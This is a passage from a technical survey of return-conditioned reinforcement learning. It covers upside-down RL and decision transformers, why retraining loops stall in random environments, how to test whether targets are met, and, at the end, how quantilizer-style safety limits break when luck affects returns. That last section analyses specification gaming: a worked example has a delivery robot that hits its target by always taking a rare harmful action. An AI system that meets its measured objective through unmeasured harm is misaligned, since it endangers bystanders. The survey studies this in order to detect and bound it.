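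Ashley and colleagues think the difference comes from the training data. The bandit agent kept only its latest 100 episodes and always acted under "more than" commands, so high returns soon dominated its memory. The CartPole agent kept every episode, including the poor early ones. Many returns can satisfy a relative command, and the mix of data determines which of them the policy produces. A user who cares about anything beyond meeting the threshold therefore still needs to test what the policy does.

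Neither task has the kind of luck that makes return conditioning fail. The gambling task does, and there replacing "exactly 1" with "at least 1" makes the policy worse. Half the plays of a₀ returned 5, so they now count as successes, along with half the plays of a₁ and all the plays of a₂. The ideal policy then takes a₀ a quarter of the time, a₁ a quarter of the time, and a₂ half the time.

| Command | Expected return | Chance of at least 1 |
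|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | −0.17 | 5/6 |
| At least 1 | −1.38 | 3/4 |

A command of "at least 10" works well in the lottery. If the data contain equal numbers of plays of a₁ and a₂, about 99% of the episodes that returned at least 10 are plays of a₂. The policy therefore takes the sure payment 99% of the time and returns 9.9 on average.

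## Retraining the policy on its own episodes

Most of the policies described so far learn once from a fixed dataset. Srivastava and colleagues' version of UDRL instead alternates between collecting episodes and learning from them. Each round has four steps.

1. Give the current policy various commands and record the episodes it produces.
2. Relabel each episode with the return or end state it actually reached, ignoring the command.
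3. Train a new policy to predict the recorded actions from the states and these labels.
4. Replace the old policy with the new one and start again.

The hope is that the data improve along with the policy. An agent told to earn 50 should produce more episodes near 50 than a random agent does, so the next policy has more examples to learn from. Some theory supported this hope for goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), a version of the loop in which the command names a state to reach in a fixed number of steps. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) report in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues proved that GCSL optimizes a lower bound on the agent's success at reaching goals. But a rising lower bound guarantees little if the true success rate is far above it, and Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025)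 point out in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that there is only limited assurance about how close the two are.

The guarantees for fixed datasets also don't establish that a retrained policy achieves the return it is asked for, because they cover only the first round of training. In later rounds, the agent imitates its own behavior rather than that of whoever produced the original data.

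### A task where the loop stalls

The 2022 paper by Štrupl and colleagues gives a counterexample with one step, two actions and two end states. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability α and otherwise to state 1. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability α and otherwise to state 0. The user commands each state equally often. The best policy always takes the action whose number matches the commanded state and succeeds with probability α.

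Suppose α is 0.6 and the first policy acts at random. Among the episodes that ended in state 1, the share that took action 1 is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The new policy therefore takes the right action 60% of the time, and its success rate is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

In the second round, the agent takes action 1 in 60% of the episodes where the command was state 1, and in 40% of those where it was state 0. Overall it still takes each action half the time. Relabelling discards the commands, so the data look exactly like those from the random policy, and training produces the same policy as before. The success rate stays at 0.52 no matter how many rounds follow.

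Starting from the best policy doesn't help, because that policy also takes each action half the time overall. One round of training lowers its success rate from 0.6 to 0.52. The appendix of the 2022 paper confirms that, for any α and from either starting point, every later policy takes the right action with probability α. In simulations with 10,000 episodes per round, the policy stayed at this level apart from small sampling errors. "Diverge" in the title therefore means moving away from the best policy, not swinging back and forth.

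The same numbers apply to returns if state 1 stands for a return of 1 and state 0 for a return of 0. The policy averages 0.52 when asked for 1 and 0.48 when asked for 0, while the two actions average 0.6 and 0.4. Changing the command shifts the average return by 0.04 out of a possible 0.2.

In general, the loop falls short of the best success rate by (2α − 1)(1 − α). The gap is largest when α is 0.75, where the loop reaches 0.625. It is zero when α is 1, because nothing is random, and when α is 0.5, because the actions make no difference.

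### Why more rounds don't help

Štrupl and colleagues rewrite the loop as a formula that turns one policy into the next. With h steps to go and a goal g,

new π(a | s, h, g) ∝ Q̄(g | s, h, a) · π̄(a | s, h).

Here π̄ is how often the agent took action a in state s, averaged over all the commands it was following. Q̄ is how often g occurred h steps after that action, also averaged over all commands. The agent's earlier response to g is only one part of these averages, so retraining can erase most of what it had learned about that command. More data would improve the estimates of π̄ and Q̄ but wouldn't change their true values.

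They use the formula to prove that the loop can't converge to the best policy in a wide class of random environments. The proof assumes only that two goals call for different actions at the last step and that every action has some chance of reaching either goal. With α at 0.6, the right action is only 1.5 times as likely as the wrong one to reach its goal. To take the right action 99% of the time, the policy needs odds of 99 to 1, so the pooled data would have to favour that action by 66 to 1. For the other goal, the same data would have to favour the other action by just as much, and it can't do both. In a deterministic environment, the wrong action never reaches the goal, so its weight is zero whatever its share of the data, and the conflict disappears.

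Eysenbach and colleagues call pooling actions across goals the averaging step, and the reweighting that follows the improvement step. If all the goals require similar actions, averaging gives the agent more examples of them. If the agent visits different states for different goals, there are no actions to pool. Averaging does harm when different goals require different actions in the same state, which Eysenbach and colleagues expect to be more common when goals and starting states vary widely and transitions are random.

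They also prove that performance can fall in every round. This can also happen in the gambling task. Suppose the first policy acts at random, and the user then commands returns of −15, −6, 1 and 5 equally often. After one round, the policy always takes a₁ when the target is −6. Half of those plays return 1, and relabelling turns them into examples of how to earn 1. With a target of 1, the share of a₁ therefore grows from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 3/5, and after n rounds it is n/(n + 2). The table compares the average return for a target of 1 in this loop with the average in a loop where the user commands only that target.

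| Round | All four targets commanded | Only a target of 1 commanded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −1.10 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −1.50 | 0.89 |
| 10 | −1.92 | 1.00 |

When retrained with all four targets, the policy eventually takes the losing gamble almost every time, and its average return approaches −2.5. When it is retrained with a single target, the odds that it chooses the sure payment double each round, and its return approaches the target.

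### Training for a single outcome

The second column of the table reflects a general result. If the user always commands the same outcome, there are no other commands to average over, so only the improvement step remains. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that exact updates then lead to the best policy for that outcome.

In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove that repeated retraining converges for a broad class of random environments. It converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took, because retraining cannot imitate an action that never occurs. For one-step tasks, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best success rate grows only with log(1/ε). For longer tasks in which later rewards count for less, their bound is on the order of 1/εᵖ rounds, where p depends on the task.

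Even the fast case can take many rounds when the actions succeed almost equally often. In the earlier example, where two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by only 1.02. A policy that starts at even odds needs 230 rounds to reach the point where it takes the better action 99% of the time.

A user can detect this kind of slow progress by measuring how much the policy changes. Russo proves an identity which implies that, in a one-step task, the proportional gain in the success rate equals the χ² divergence between the new and old policies, a measure of how far the action probabilities moved. In the two-action task, the first round raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.52, a gain of 4%, and the divergence is 0.04. The identity assumes a single definition of success. When the user commands several goals, a policy can stop changing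 while it is still well short of the best, as happens at 0.52.

UDRL's memory of high-scoring episodes can unintentionally narrow its commands to a single value. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) describe a case where this helps. If the only returns are 0 and 1, and labels always cover the rest of the episode, the memory gradually fills with returns of 1 and every command becomes 1. Retraining then becomes reward-weighted regression, an older method that provably converges to the best policy.

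They also say the memory does harm when high returns are rare, moderate returns are easy to reach, and attempts at a high return often end badly. The gambling task meets these conditions. The memory would fill with returns of 5, all from a₀, and the agent would average −5.

### Correcting for the average

A user who wants one policy to follow many commands can't train for only one of them. Eysenbach and colleagues propose to cancel the averaging step instead. Their method, normalized outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning, trains a second policy that predicts the recorded actions without seeing any goal. It then combines three policies:

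new π(a | s, g) ∝ [relabelled π(a | s, g) / pooled π(a | s)] · old π(a | s, g).

The ratio in brackets measures how much more often an action led to g than the agent's actions usually did. Multiplying this ratio by the old policy for g, rather than by the pooled policy, preserves what the agent had already learned about that goal.

In the two-action task, each round now multiplies the odds of the right action by 1.5, so they reach 2.25 to 1 after two rounds and about 58 to 1 after ten. The success rate rises from 0.52 after the first round to 0.54 after the second and 0.597 after the tenth, close to the maximum of 0.6. In the gambling task, the corrected loop gives the second column of the table even if the user commands all four targets.

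Longer episodes need another correction. Whether an early action leads to g depends on what the agent does afterwards, and in relabelled episodes the agent may have been pursuing something else. The provable version of the method therefore keeps a relabelled episode only if the policy for the new goal would have produced it with nearly the same probability as the policy for the old one. If the ratio of the two probabilities is within ε of 1, the final policy's shortfall is at most

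2γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the factor by which each later reward is discounted. With γ at 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can collect more than 10, and the bound is 180ε. It is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.06, which could mean discarding most of the data. Eysenbach and colleagues found this filter unnecessary in practice and left it out of their main experiments, so the version they tested isn't quite the one with the guarantee.

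On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, normalization improved the median result by only 3%. When the tasks were changed to make the data unbalanced, the median improvement rose to 149% with a skewed mix of actions and 62% with a skewed mix of goals. In a small navigation task where one goal came up nine times as often as the other, the ordinary loop failed to learn the best route to the rarer goal, while the normalized version came close to it. These results suggest that existing benchmarks may be easy because their data happen to be nearly balanced.

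### Environments that are almost deterministic

Practitioners have mostly used the uncorrected loop, often with good results, and the 2022 paper did not explain why it works as well as it does. In a 2025 analysis, Štrupl and colleagues attribute this partly to many test environments having very little randomness. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, so the results concern the loop itself rather than errors in training.

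In a fully deterministic environment, one round of retraining is provably enough if the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The retrained policy then always fulfils any command that the agent can encounter and can fulfil from its current state, and this remains true after later rounds.

Real environments are rarely perfectly deterministic, so it matters whether a little randomness lowers the success rate only a little. Štrupl and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of rounds, the probability of fulfilling a command approaches its value in the deterministic environment as the randomness shrinks to zero. The success rate is therefore continuous at deterministic environments, but it can be discontinuous elsewhere. They construct a partly random environment where an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities makes the success rate after two rounds jump.

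The policy itself can change abruptly even when the environment is almost deterministic. If two actions both reach the goal, a tiny amount of randomness can change how often the agent chooses each one. The total probability of choosing one or the other still approaches 1, so the agent reaches its goal about as often as before. But a user who prefers one action, for example because it is safer, can't rely on the agent to keep choosing it.

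The proof for a fixed number of rounds doesn't extend to endless training, because the amount of randomness it allows may shrink with each round. For endless training, the analysis covers two special cases, one with a condition on which starting states and commands occur, and one where the deterministic environment has a unique best policy. It also uses the transition probabilities to derive explicit bounds on the remaining error.

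The two-action task belongs to the second case because each goal has only one right action. The task's error can be calculated exactly. An action leads to the wrong state with probability ε = 1 − α.

| ε | Best success rate | Success rate of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9802 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

When ε is small, the loop fails about twice as often as the best policy, so the extra error is roughly as large as the randomness. Similarly, if a₁ in the gambling task returned 1 in only 1% of plays instead of half, its share under a target of 1 would settle at about 1% instead of growing towards 100%.

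Further rounds do not reduce the error in either calculation. Štrupl and colleagues likewise say that their results for a fixed number of rounds suggest the first round is as effective as any later one. This conclusion assumes unlimited data. With limited episodes, later rounds can still help by producing returns that the first policy almost never reached, which may be the main practical reason to run the loop.

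### What carries over to Online Decision Transformers

Online Decision Transformer (Zheng et al., 2022) continues training a Decision Transformer on its own episodes. The policy outputs probabilities for the possible actions instead of a single action, and entropy regularization during training encourages it to keep some randomness. Its return labels always cover the rest of the episode, as in the original Decision Transformer.

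In the 2025 analysis, an ordinary Decision Transformer trained on a fixed dataset corresponds to one round of the loop, and Online Decision Transformer to many. The proof that one round is enough in a deterministic environment also holds when labels always run to the end of the episode, and Štrupl and colleagues say the continuity results can be adapted in the same way. The weakness in random environments remains too, since the two-action task has only one step and all its labels already run to the end.

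Mixing a small share of uniformly random action into each new policy approximates the entropy regularization. The loop with this mixing has been proved stable in the long run without either of the two special conditions. But if 10% of the policy is uniformly random, the agent in the two-action task succeeds only 95% of the time, even when nothing in the environment is random.

The framework matches Online Decision Transformer most closely when all the reward comes at the end of the episode. If rewards arrive earlier, the model also conditions on the reward collected so far, and the framework fits only partly. The analysis also assumes fixed-length episodes and training only on fresh episodes, whereas Online Decision Transformer also trains on stored older ones.

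## Measuring whether the target is met and diagnosing misses

Testing whether a return-conditioned policy meets its targets requires setting many different targets and recording the returns, whichever method produced the policy. A plot of average returns can still mislead if the test uses too few episodes or a convenient range of targets.

### A test procedure

1. Draw a histogram of the returns in the training data. For a method that trains on other labels, such as ESPER's cluster averages, use those labels.
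2. Choose targets across the range of the data, as Tanaka and colleagues do with their seven equally spaced ones. Add any target the user particularly cares about, and one or two above the highest recorded return.
3. Train at least three policies that differ only in their random seed, and run each one at every target. Keep the return of every episode as well as the averages.
4. Plot achieved return against target, over the histogram, with a diagonal line for a perfect match. Mark the targets that lie outside the data. Paster and colleagues do this by shading those regions.
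5. Take some of the returns the policy achieved and set them as new targets from the same starting state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses this check in a deterministic grid world, on an agent trained to bring its return as close as possible to a target. A miss doesn't prove that the agent is badly trained, because perhaps no sequence of actions gives exactly the original target. But a return the agent has just achieved is certainly possible. In a random environment, an agent that can't repeat a return may have got it by luck.

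The choice of targets can greatly change the measured error. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay dataset, RADT's error is 1.8 in Tanaka and colleagues' tests and 50.2 in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*. The later paper sets some targets that are probably above any return in the dataset, uses a different scale, and reports root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. Errors from two papers are comparable only if both use the same targets, scale and formula.

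### How many episodes to run

If the returns at a given target have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n episodes has a standard error of σ/√n. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. To estimate the average return to within ±w, one therefore needs

n = (1.96 σ / w)²

episodes. A pilot run of about 30 episodes gives a rough value for σ.

| Standard deviation of returns | Episodes for ±5 | Episodes for ±2 | Episodes for ±1 |
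|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 97 | 385 |
| 50 | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |

Both rows are realistic. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) compared the Decision Transformer with other methods on a simulated mobile network. The agent adjusts the signal strength a phone needs to connect to each base station. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the Decision Transformer's returns had a standard deviation of 9.7 when the users' movements varied little and 51.6 when they varied a lot.

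In the more variable setting, the Decision Transformer averaged 81.5 and Conservative Q-Learning 84.8, over 30 episodes each. If the episodes were independent, the difference of 3.3 has a standard error of about 12.7, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better. Estimating the difference to within 3.3 would take about 1,700 episodes per method. Fewer would be enough if both methods were tested on the same user movements, because much of the random variation would cancel out.

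If the user cares about reaching a threshold, the quantity to estimate is the probability p of reaching it, and σ is √(p(1 − p)). Estimating an 80% success rate to within five percentage points takes 246 episodes. If none of n test episodes falls short, the true shortfall rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 300 successful episodes rule out only rates above 1%.

Running more episodes doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between trained policies. In Tanaka and colleagues' tests, for example, the Decision Transformer's error of 184 on Qbert had a standard error of 137 across three seeds. In such a case, training more policies is better than testing the same three for longer.

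### Separating the average miss from the spread

The squared error from the first section has two parts, which call for different repairs. Let m be the expected return E[R]. The miss in one episode is R − g = (m − g) + (R − m), and its square is

(R − g)² = (m − g)² + 2(m − g)(R − m) + (R − m)².

The middle term averages to zero over many episodes, because R − m does. This leaves

E[(R − g)²] = (m − g)² + Var(R).

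For example, suppose two policies have a target of 50. Policy A returns 44 or 52 with equal probability, and policy B returns 0 or 96.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 48 | 48 |
| Squared miss of the average | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 16 | 2,304 |
| Mean squared error | 20 | 2,308 |
| Mean absolute error | 4 | 48 |
| Chance of at least 50 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A plot of averages would show the two policies at the same point. Better training or a slightly higher target might correct the average shortfall of 2, but that would remove only a fifth of A's squared error and less than 0.2% of B's. The shortfall is also much harder to detect in B, because estimating the average to within 2 takes about 2,200 episodes for B and 16 for A.

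A policy may be able to avoid some of the variance in its returns. In the gambling task with a target of 1, the return-conditioned policy has a mean squared error of 8.17. Of this, 1.36 comes from the difference between the average return and the target, 4.08 from the random payouts of a₁, and 2.72 from the policy's random choice between a₁ and a₂. The policy could avoid all of this error by always choosing a₂, which always returns 1. If every action had random payouts, some variance would remain whatever the policy did.

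A small sample also tends to make the average return look further from the target than it is. The squared gap between the observed average and the target exceeds the true squared gap by Var(R)/n on average, so one should subtract an estimate of this amount. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* runs 30 episodes per target. If its returns varied as much as those in the mobile network, with a standard deviation of 50, even a perfectly consistent policy would appear to have an error of about 50/√30 ≈ 9.1, close to Q-align DT's average of 9.0. The effect is probably small for the paper's robots, which have deterministic dynamics, but it would matter in a random environment.

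*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* measures the error of single decisions, which avoids the noise of whole episodes. The error of an action a after history h is |g − Q*(h, a)|, where g is the target and Q* again assumes the best later actions. The paper's method, Doctor, is designed to keep this error small. At each step, a transformer generates N candidate actions for slightly different targets, and Doctor takes the one whose estimated value is closest to g. The error is then at most ρ + 2ε, where ρ is the error of the best candidate and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. Increasing N can reduce ρ but not ε. On the medium datasets, removing this selection step raised the mean absolute error of the episode returns from 16.2 to 26.2 on HalfCheetah and from 12.0 to 28.6 on Walker.

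However, the error of single decisions is an unreliable measure of success because it can be large when nothing is wrong. In the earlier survival task with a target of 50, if episodes can last 1,000 steps, most early actions have a value near 1,000, but the agent can still meet the target by stopping in time.

### Choosing a measure

A game developer who sets an opponent's strength over thousands of matches cares about the average return, so the right measure is the gap m − g at each target. The gaps should not be averaged across targets, because overshooting the low ones would cancel out undershooting the high ones. If the developer only needs several opponents of increasing skill, a higher target only has to give a higher average return.

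A doctor who treats one patient needs each episode's return to be close to the target. Mean absolute error suits this case if harm grows in proportion to the miss, and root mean squared error suits it if large misses are disproportionately bad. A network operator who has promised a minimum level of service should instead measure how often the return reaches the threshold, and how far it falls short when it doesn't.

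The return may also leave out something the user cares about, so *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification* reports adverse events alongside the clinical return in its simulated medical tests.

### Finding the cause of a miss

| What the test shows | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The same return at every target | The network ignores the command | Change only the target in a fixed history and compare the action probabilities |
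| A miss that more data doesn't cure | Luck in the data | Repeat the actions from successful episodes in a simulator and see how often they succeed again |
| A miss that shrinks with more data | Poor return coverage | Count the training episodes with returns near the target |
| A collapse above the highest recorded return | Extrapolation | Remove the best episodes, retrain, and see whether the collapse starts at a lower target |
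| A good average with a wide spread | Randomness in the environment | Repeat one fixed sequence of actions from the same start and measure the spread |

It makes sense to check for a flat curve first, because more data won't improve a network that ignores its target. A policy with a flat curve can still look accurate near one target. On the Ant medium dataset, Tanaka and colleagues found that a transformer called StARformer had small errors at two neighbouring targets but an average error of 32.8 over all seven, which is worse than always returning the middle value. If the action probabilities change with the target but the return doesn't, the data may contain too few different returns. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that some curves are flat because the models overfit to the most common returns in the data.

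One can separate luck from poor coverage as the cause of a miss by retraining on random fractions of the dataset, as Paster and colleagues did from 5% upwards. The fractions should be random so that the mix of behaviour stays the same. A target may be so rare that even the full dataset has only a handful of examples, in which case the miss persists and looks like luck, so one also needs to count the episodes with returns near the target.

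A more direct test of coverage is to remove the episodes with returns near a target the policy follows well, then retrain. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification* removed the highest-return episodes from two robot datasets. The Decision Transformer then often strayed from its targets where examples were scarce, while Doctor matched its targets most closely. Removing the best episodes also helps explain why achieved return levels off at high targets. If the plateau falls along with the highest recorded return, the limit came from the data, but if it doesn't move, the limit may lie in the task itself.

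A wide spread in returns can come from the environment, as in the gambling task, or from the policy. If a fixed sequence of actions always gives the same return, the spread comes from the policy's random choices or from different starting states.

### Test environments with controlled randomness

The nearly deterministic D4RL and Atari tasks are of little use for studying luck, but they are a good control because luck can't explain a miss there. The most informative experiment runs the same task without randomness and then with several levels of it.

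- The environment must already be random when the behaviour policy collects the data. Helson and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison added randomness only after training on deterministic data. Such data contain no lucky successes, so the test measures how well a policy copes with unfamiliar disturbances.
- Some of the recorded behaviour should succeed only through luck. In Paster and colleagues' Connect Four data, half the games come from a player that always plays in the rightmost column and hopes the opponent won't block it. In the mobile network, more variable movement made the returns of the expert and a weaker policy overlap much more, so the weaker one sometimes won by chance.
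- If the environment sometimes replaces the agent's action, the dataset should record the action the agent chose. Recording the replacement would make luck look like a choice.
- The best achievable return usually changes with the amount of randomness, so it needs a new estimate at each level.

*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) provides four Atari games with several types of adjustable randomness. The game can replace the agent's action or add events the agent doesn't control. In Breakout, for instance, the ball can have a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it or earning a reward. Both types test whether a policy imitates actions that succeeded by luck. The rules can also change over time, which tests what happens when the data no longer match the environment. Parts of the screen can be invisible, which tests the effect of hidden information.

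Randomness that affects only the reward needs a separate test, because ESPER can't detect it. One such test is possible in the mobile network, where Helson and colleagues add random fading to the signal when they calculate the reward, but not to the signal strengths that the agent observes.

### Few benchmarks compare targets with returns under randomness

Few benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 seem to compare commanded and achieved returns in random environments. Barsainyan and colleagues use a random environment, but the two methods they test learn a model of the game and are not return-conditioned policies. Helson and colleagues train Decision Transformers in a random environment but compare average scores, not how closely returns match a range of targets. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* vary the target systematically,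 but in deterministic tasks.

The closest is the medical simulation in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification*, where patients respond differently to the same treatment and the agent can't fully observe their condition. The paper evaluates policies over 1,000 simulated runs and reports that changing the target trades clinical return against the risk of adverse events. This is evidence that the target influences treatment, but it doesn't show that the return matches the target. The mobile network may be the easiest place to test that, since its simulator is public and Helson and colleagues have already trained Decision Transformers at two levels of randomness. The test would still need a range of targets and many more than 30 episodes at each.

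## How far conditioning can raise the risk of rare harmful actions

A policy can meet its target exactly and still do damage that the return doesn't measure. Suppose the behaviour policy took some harmful action in one episode out of ten thousand. A return-conditioned policy might take it more often, but if luck doesn't affect the return, the limit on how much more often depends only on how common the target is in the data. The same limit applies to a theoretical agent called a quantilizer, where it is easier to see.

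### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. Maximizing is risky when the utility function leaves out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and accidentally causes a crash.

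A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted behaviour, such as a person doing the same job. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of D. With q = 0.1, it takes a random action from the best tenth of what the person might do. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 its choice approaches the best action the person might take.

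To prove the guarantee, go down the ranking from the best action and add up the probabilities under D until they reach q. The quantilizer takes each action above this point with probability D(a)/q. The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which is at most D(a)/q, and lower actions get none. Every action therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking a. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

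expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q.

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. If a person takes a disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that person's behavior takes it at most once in 1,000. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top tenth.

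No other strategy gets more expected utility under the same limit. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, a cost that falls only on that action breaks the limit. So no action's probability can exceed D(a)/q, and the best strategy gives the top-ranked actions this maximum until the probabilities sum to one. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that many ways of combining imitation with optimization offer no such protection. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the two usually chooses a single action. If actions are continuous, any single action has probability zero under D, so its hidden cost could be arbitrarily large.

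The limit applies to useful actions too, so a brilliant action that a person takes once in 10,000 decisions becomes at most ten times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful.

### The same limit for conditioning

Conditioning on an event has a similar effect on probabilities. Suppose an event E, such as "the return was 50", happens in a fraction p of the behaviour policy's episodes. If we keep only those episodes, each has its old probability divided by p, and all others have probability zero. So for every trajectory τ,

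P(τ | E) ≤ P(τ) / p,

and the same step as before gives

expected cost given E ≤ (expected cost under the behaviour policy) / p.

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, an ideal return-conditioned policy generates exactly this selection of episodes, so the limit applies to it, with p equal to the return coverage. Conditioning can therefore raise the expected cost at most tenfold if 10% of episodes achieved the target, and at most a thousandfold if one in 1,000 did.

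The limit depends on whether the user asks for at least a given return or exactly that return. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes conditioning on a percentile of past rewards, such as the 95th, as a way to implement a quantilizer. If the command means "at least the 95th percentile", p is about 0.05 and the limit is 20. If it means exactly the 95th-percentile return, and only one episode in 1,000 had that return, p is 0.001 and the limit is 1,000.

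The limit is almost worthless for very specific conditions. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) applies this reasoning to language models such as GPT-3, treating a prompt as a condition and q as the probability that a person would write it. If a prompt has 20 words, each with a probability of 1/10 given the words before it, q is 10⁻²⁰. The limit then allows harm to rise by a factor of up to 10²⁰, though the actual increase may be far smaller.

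### How luck breaks the limit

When chance affects the return, the policy no longer reproduces the selected episodes, and the limit can fail badly. Consider a delivery robot that earns 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. Half the time the road is clear, and the robot is on time whatever it does. The other half, the road is blocked, and the robot is on time only if it takes action x, which is driving along a crowded pavement. The behaviour policy takes x in 1% of the episodes where the road is blocked. The return doesn't include the danger to pedestrians, so we measure it with a separate cost, which is 1 whenever the robot takes x.

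Under the behaviour policy, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the probability of success is 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505. If the limit held, a policy with a target of 1 would have an expected cost of at most

0.005 / 0.505 ≈ 0.0099.

But when the road is blocked, every recorded success used x. The reweighting formula gives

π(x | blocked, success) = 0.01 × 1 / 0.01 = 1,

so the policy takes x every time the road is blocked. Its expected cost is 0.5, about 50 times the supposed limit and 100 times the behaviour policy's cost.

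| Episode | Behaviour policy | Recorded successes | Policy with a target of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, on time | 0.5 | 0.9901 | 0.5 |
| Blocked road, takes x, on time | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| Blocked road, avoids x, late | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Harm is rare among the recorded successes because the road was clear in nearly all of them. The policy can't make the road clear, and half the time the road isn't clear, so the policy can succeed only by taking the harmful action. Any policy that always succeeds in this environment therefore has an expected cost of 0.5.

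The policy still achieves its target return of exactly 1 in every episode, so it satisfies all three definitions from the first section. A plot of achieved return against target would show a perfect match at 1, and a user would discover the problem only by recording the harm separately.

Making the behaviour policy more careful hardly helps. The next table varies how often the road is blocked and how often the behaviour policy takes x when it is blocked.

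| Chance of a blocked road | Chance of x when blocked | Behaviour policy's cost | Supposed limit | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

Across the first three rows, the behaviour policy becomes a thousand times safer, while the conditioned policy remains just as dangerous. However rare x is, it accounts for all the successes on a blocked road. If x never occurs, there are no such successes to imitate, and the conditioned policy's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates. In the last row, total harm is low because the environment is almost deterministic. But the conditioned policy still causes 100 times as much harm as the behaviour policy, which would matter if the harm were severe enough.

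Russo states that exact success conditioning "cannot degrade performance or induce dangerous distribution shift". Performance does not degrade here, since the success rate rises from 0.505 to 1. But the claim about distribution shift can't mean that rare actions stay rare. On a blocked road, the success rate rises from 0.01 to 1, a proportional gain of 99, and the χ² divergence between the old and new policies is also 99, as Russo's identity requires. The limit on how far the policy can move depends on the data, and it allows a very large move where success was rare. The policy can therefore take a very rare action every time, though it never takes one that is absent from the data.

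### Where the excess comes from

At each step, the conditioned policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probability of an action by the ratio

P(success | history, action) / P(success | history).

Conditioning doesn't change the environment's own probabilities, so it multiplies the probability of a whole episode by the product of these ratios. In a deterministic environment, the ratios cancel from one step to the next, as in the proof of the shortfall theorem, and their product is 1/p for a successful episode.

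With luck, the chance of success also changes between actions, when the environment responds, and the terms no longer cancel. For a successful episode, the product becomes

(1/p) × product over steps of [P(success | history, action) / P(success | history, action, response)].

Each factor in brackets is the chance of success just before the environment responds, divided by the chance just after. The robot's chance of success is 0.505 as it sets out and falls to 0.01 when it finds the road blocked, so the factor is 0.505/0.01 = 50.5. Multiplying by 1/p, or 1.98, gives 100, so the conditioned policy takes x 100 times as often as the behaviour policy did. On a clear road, the factor is 0.505/1, and the product is exactly 1.

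The factor therefore rises above 1 after bad luck and falls below 1 after good luck. After bad luck, the behaviour policy rarely succeeded, so its few successes may all have used extreme actions, which the conditioned policy then copies. The same can happen when an early loss raises the return-to-go. If the behaviour policy recovered from such losses only by playing recklessly, a conditioned policy that keeps its original target will also play recklessly.

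The factors also multiply over an episode. Suppose success requires two on-time deliveries, and whether the road is blocked on one trip is independent of the other. The limit would allow the robot to take x on both trips in about one episode in 10,000. The policy does so in one episode in four, or about 2,550 times as often.

A user can still calculate a valid limit in the original example by treating each state of the road separately. On a clear road, the behaviour policy's cost is 0. On a blocked road, its cost is 0.01 and success has probability 0.01, so the cost after conditioning can be as high as 1. Averaged over both states, the limit is 0.5, which matches the actual cost. With several chance events, a user would have to repeat this calculation after each one, and the limit would quickly become too loose to use. Comparing success rates across states can still warn the user of a possible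 problem. If success is common overall but very rare in a state the agent can't avoid, it is worth checking what the agent did there in the successful episodes.

### Labels that restore the limit

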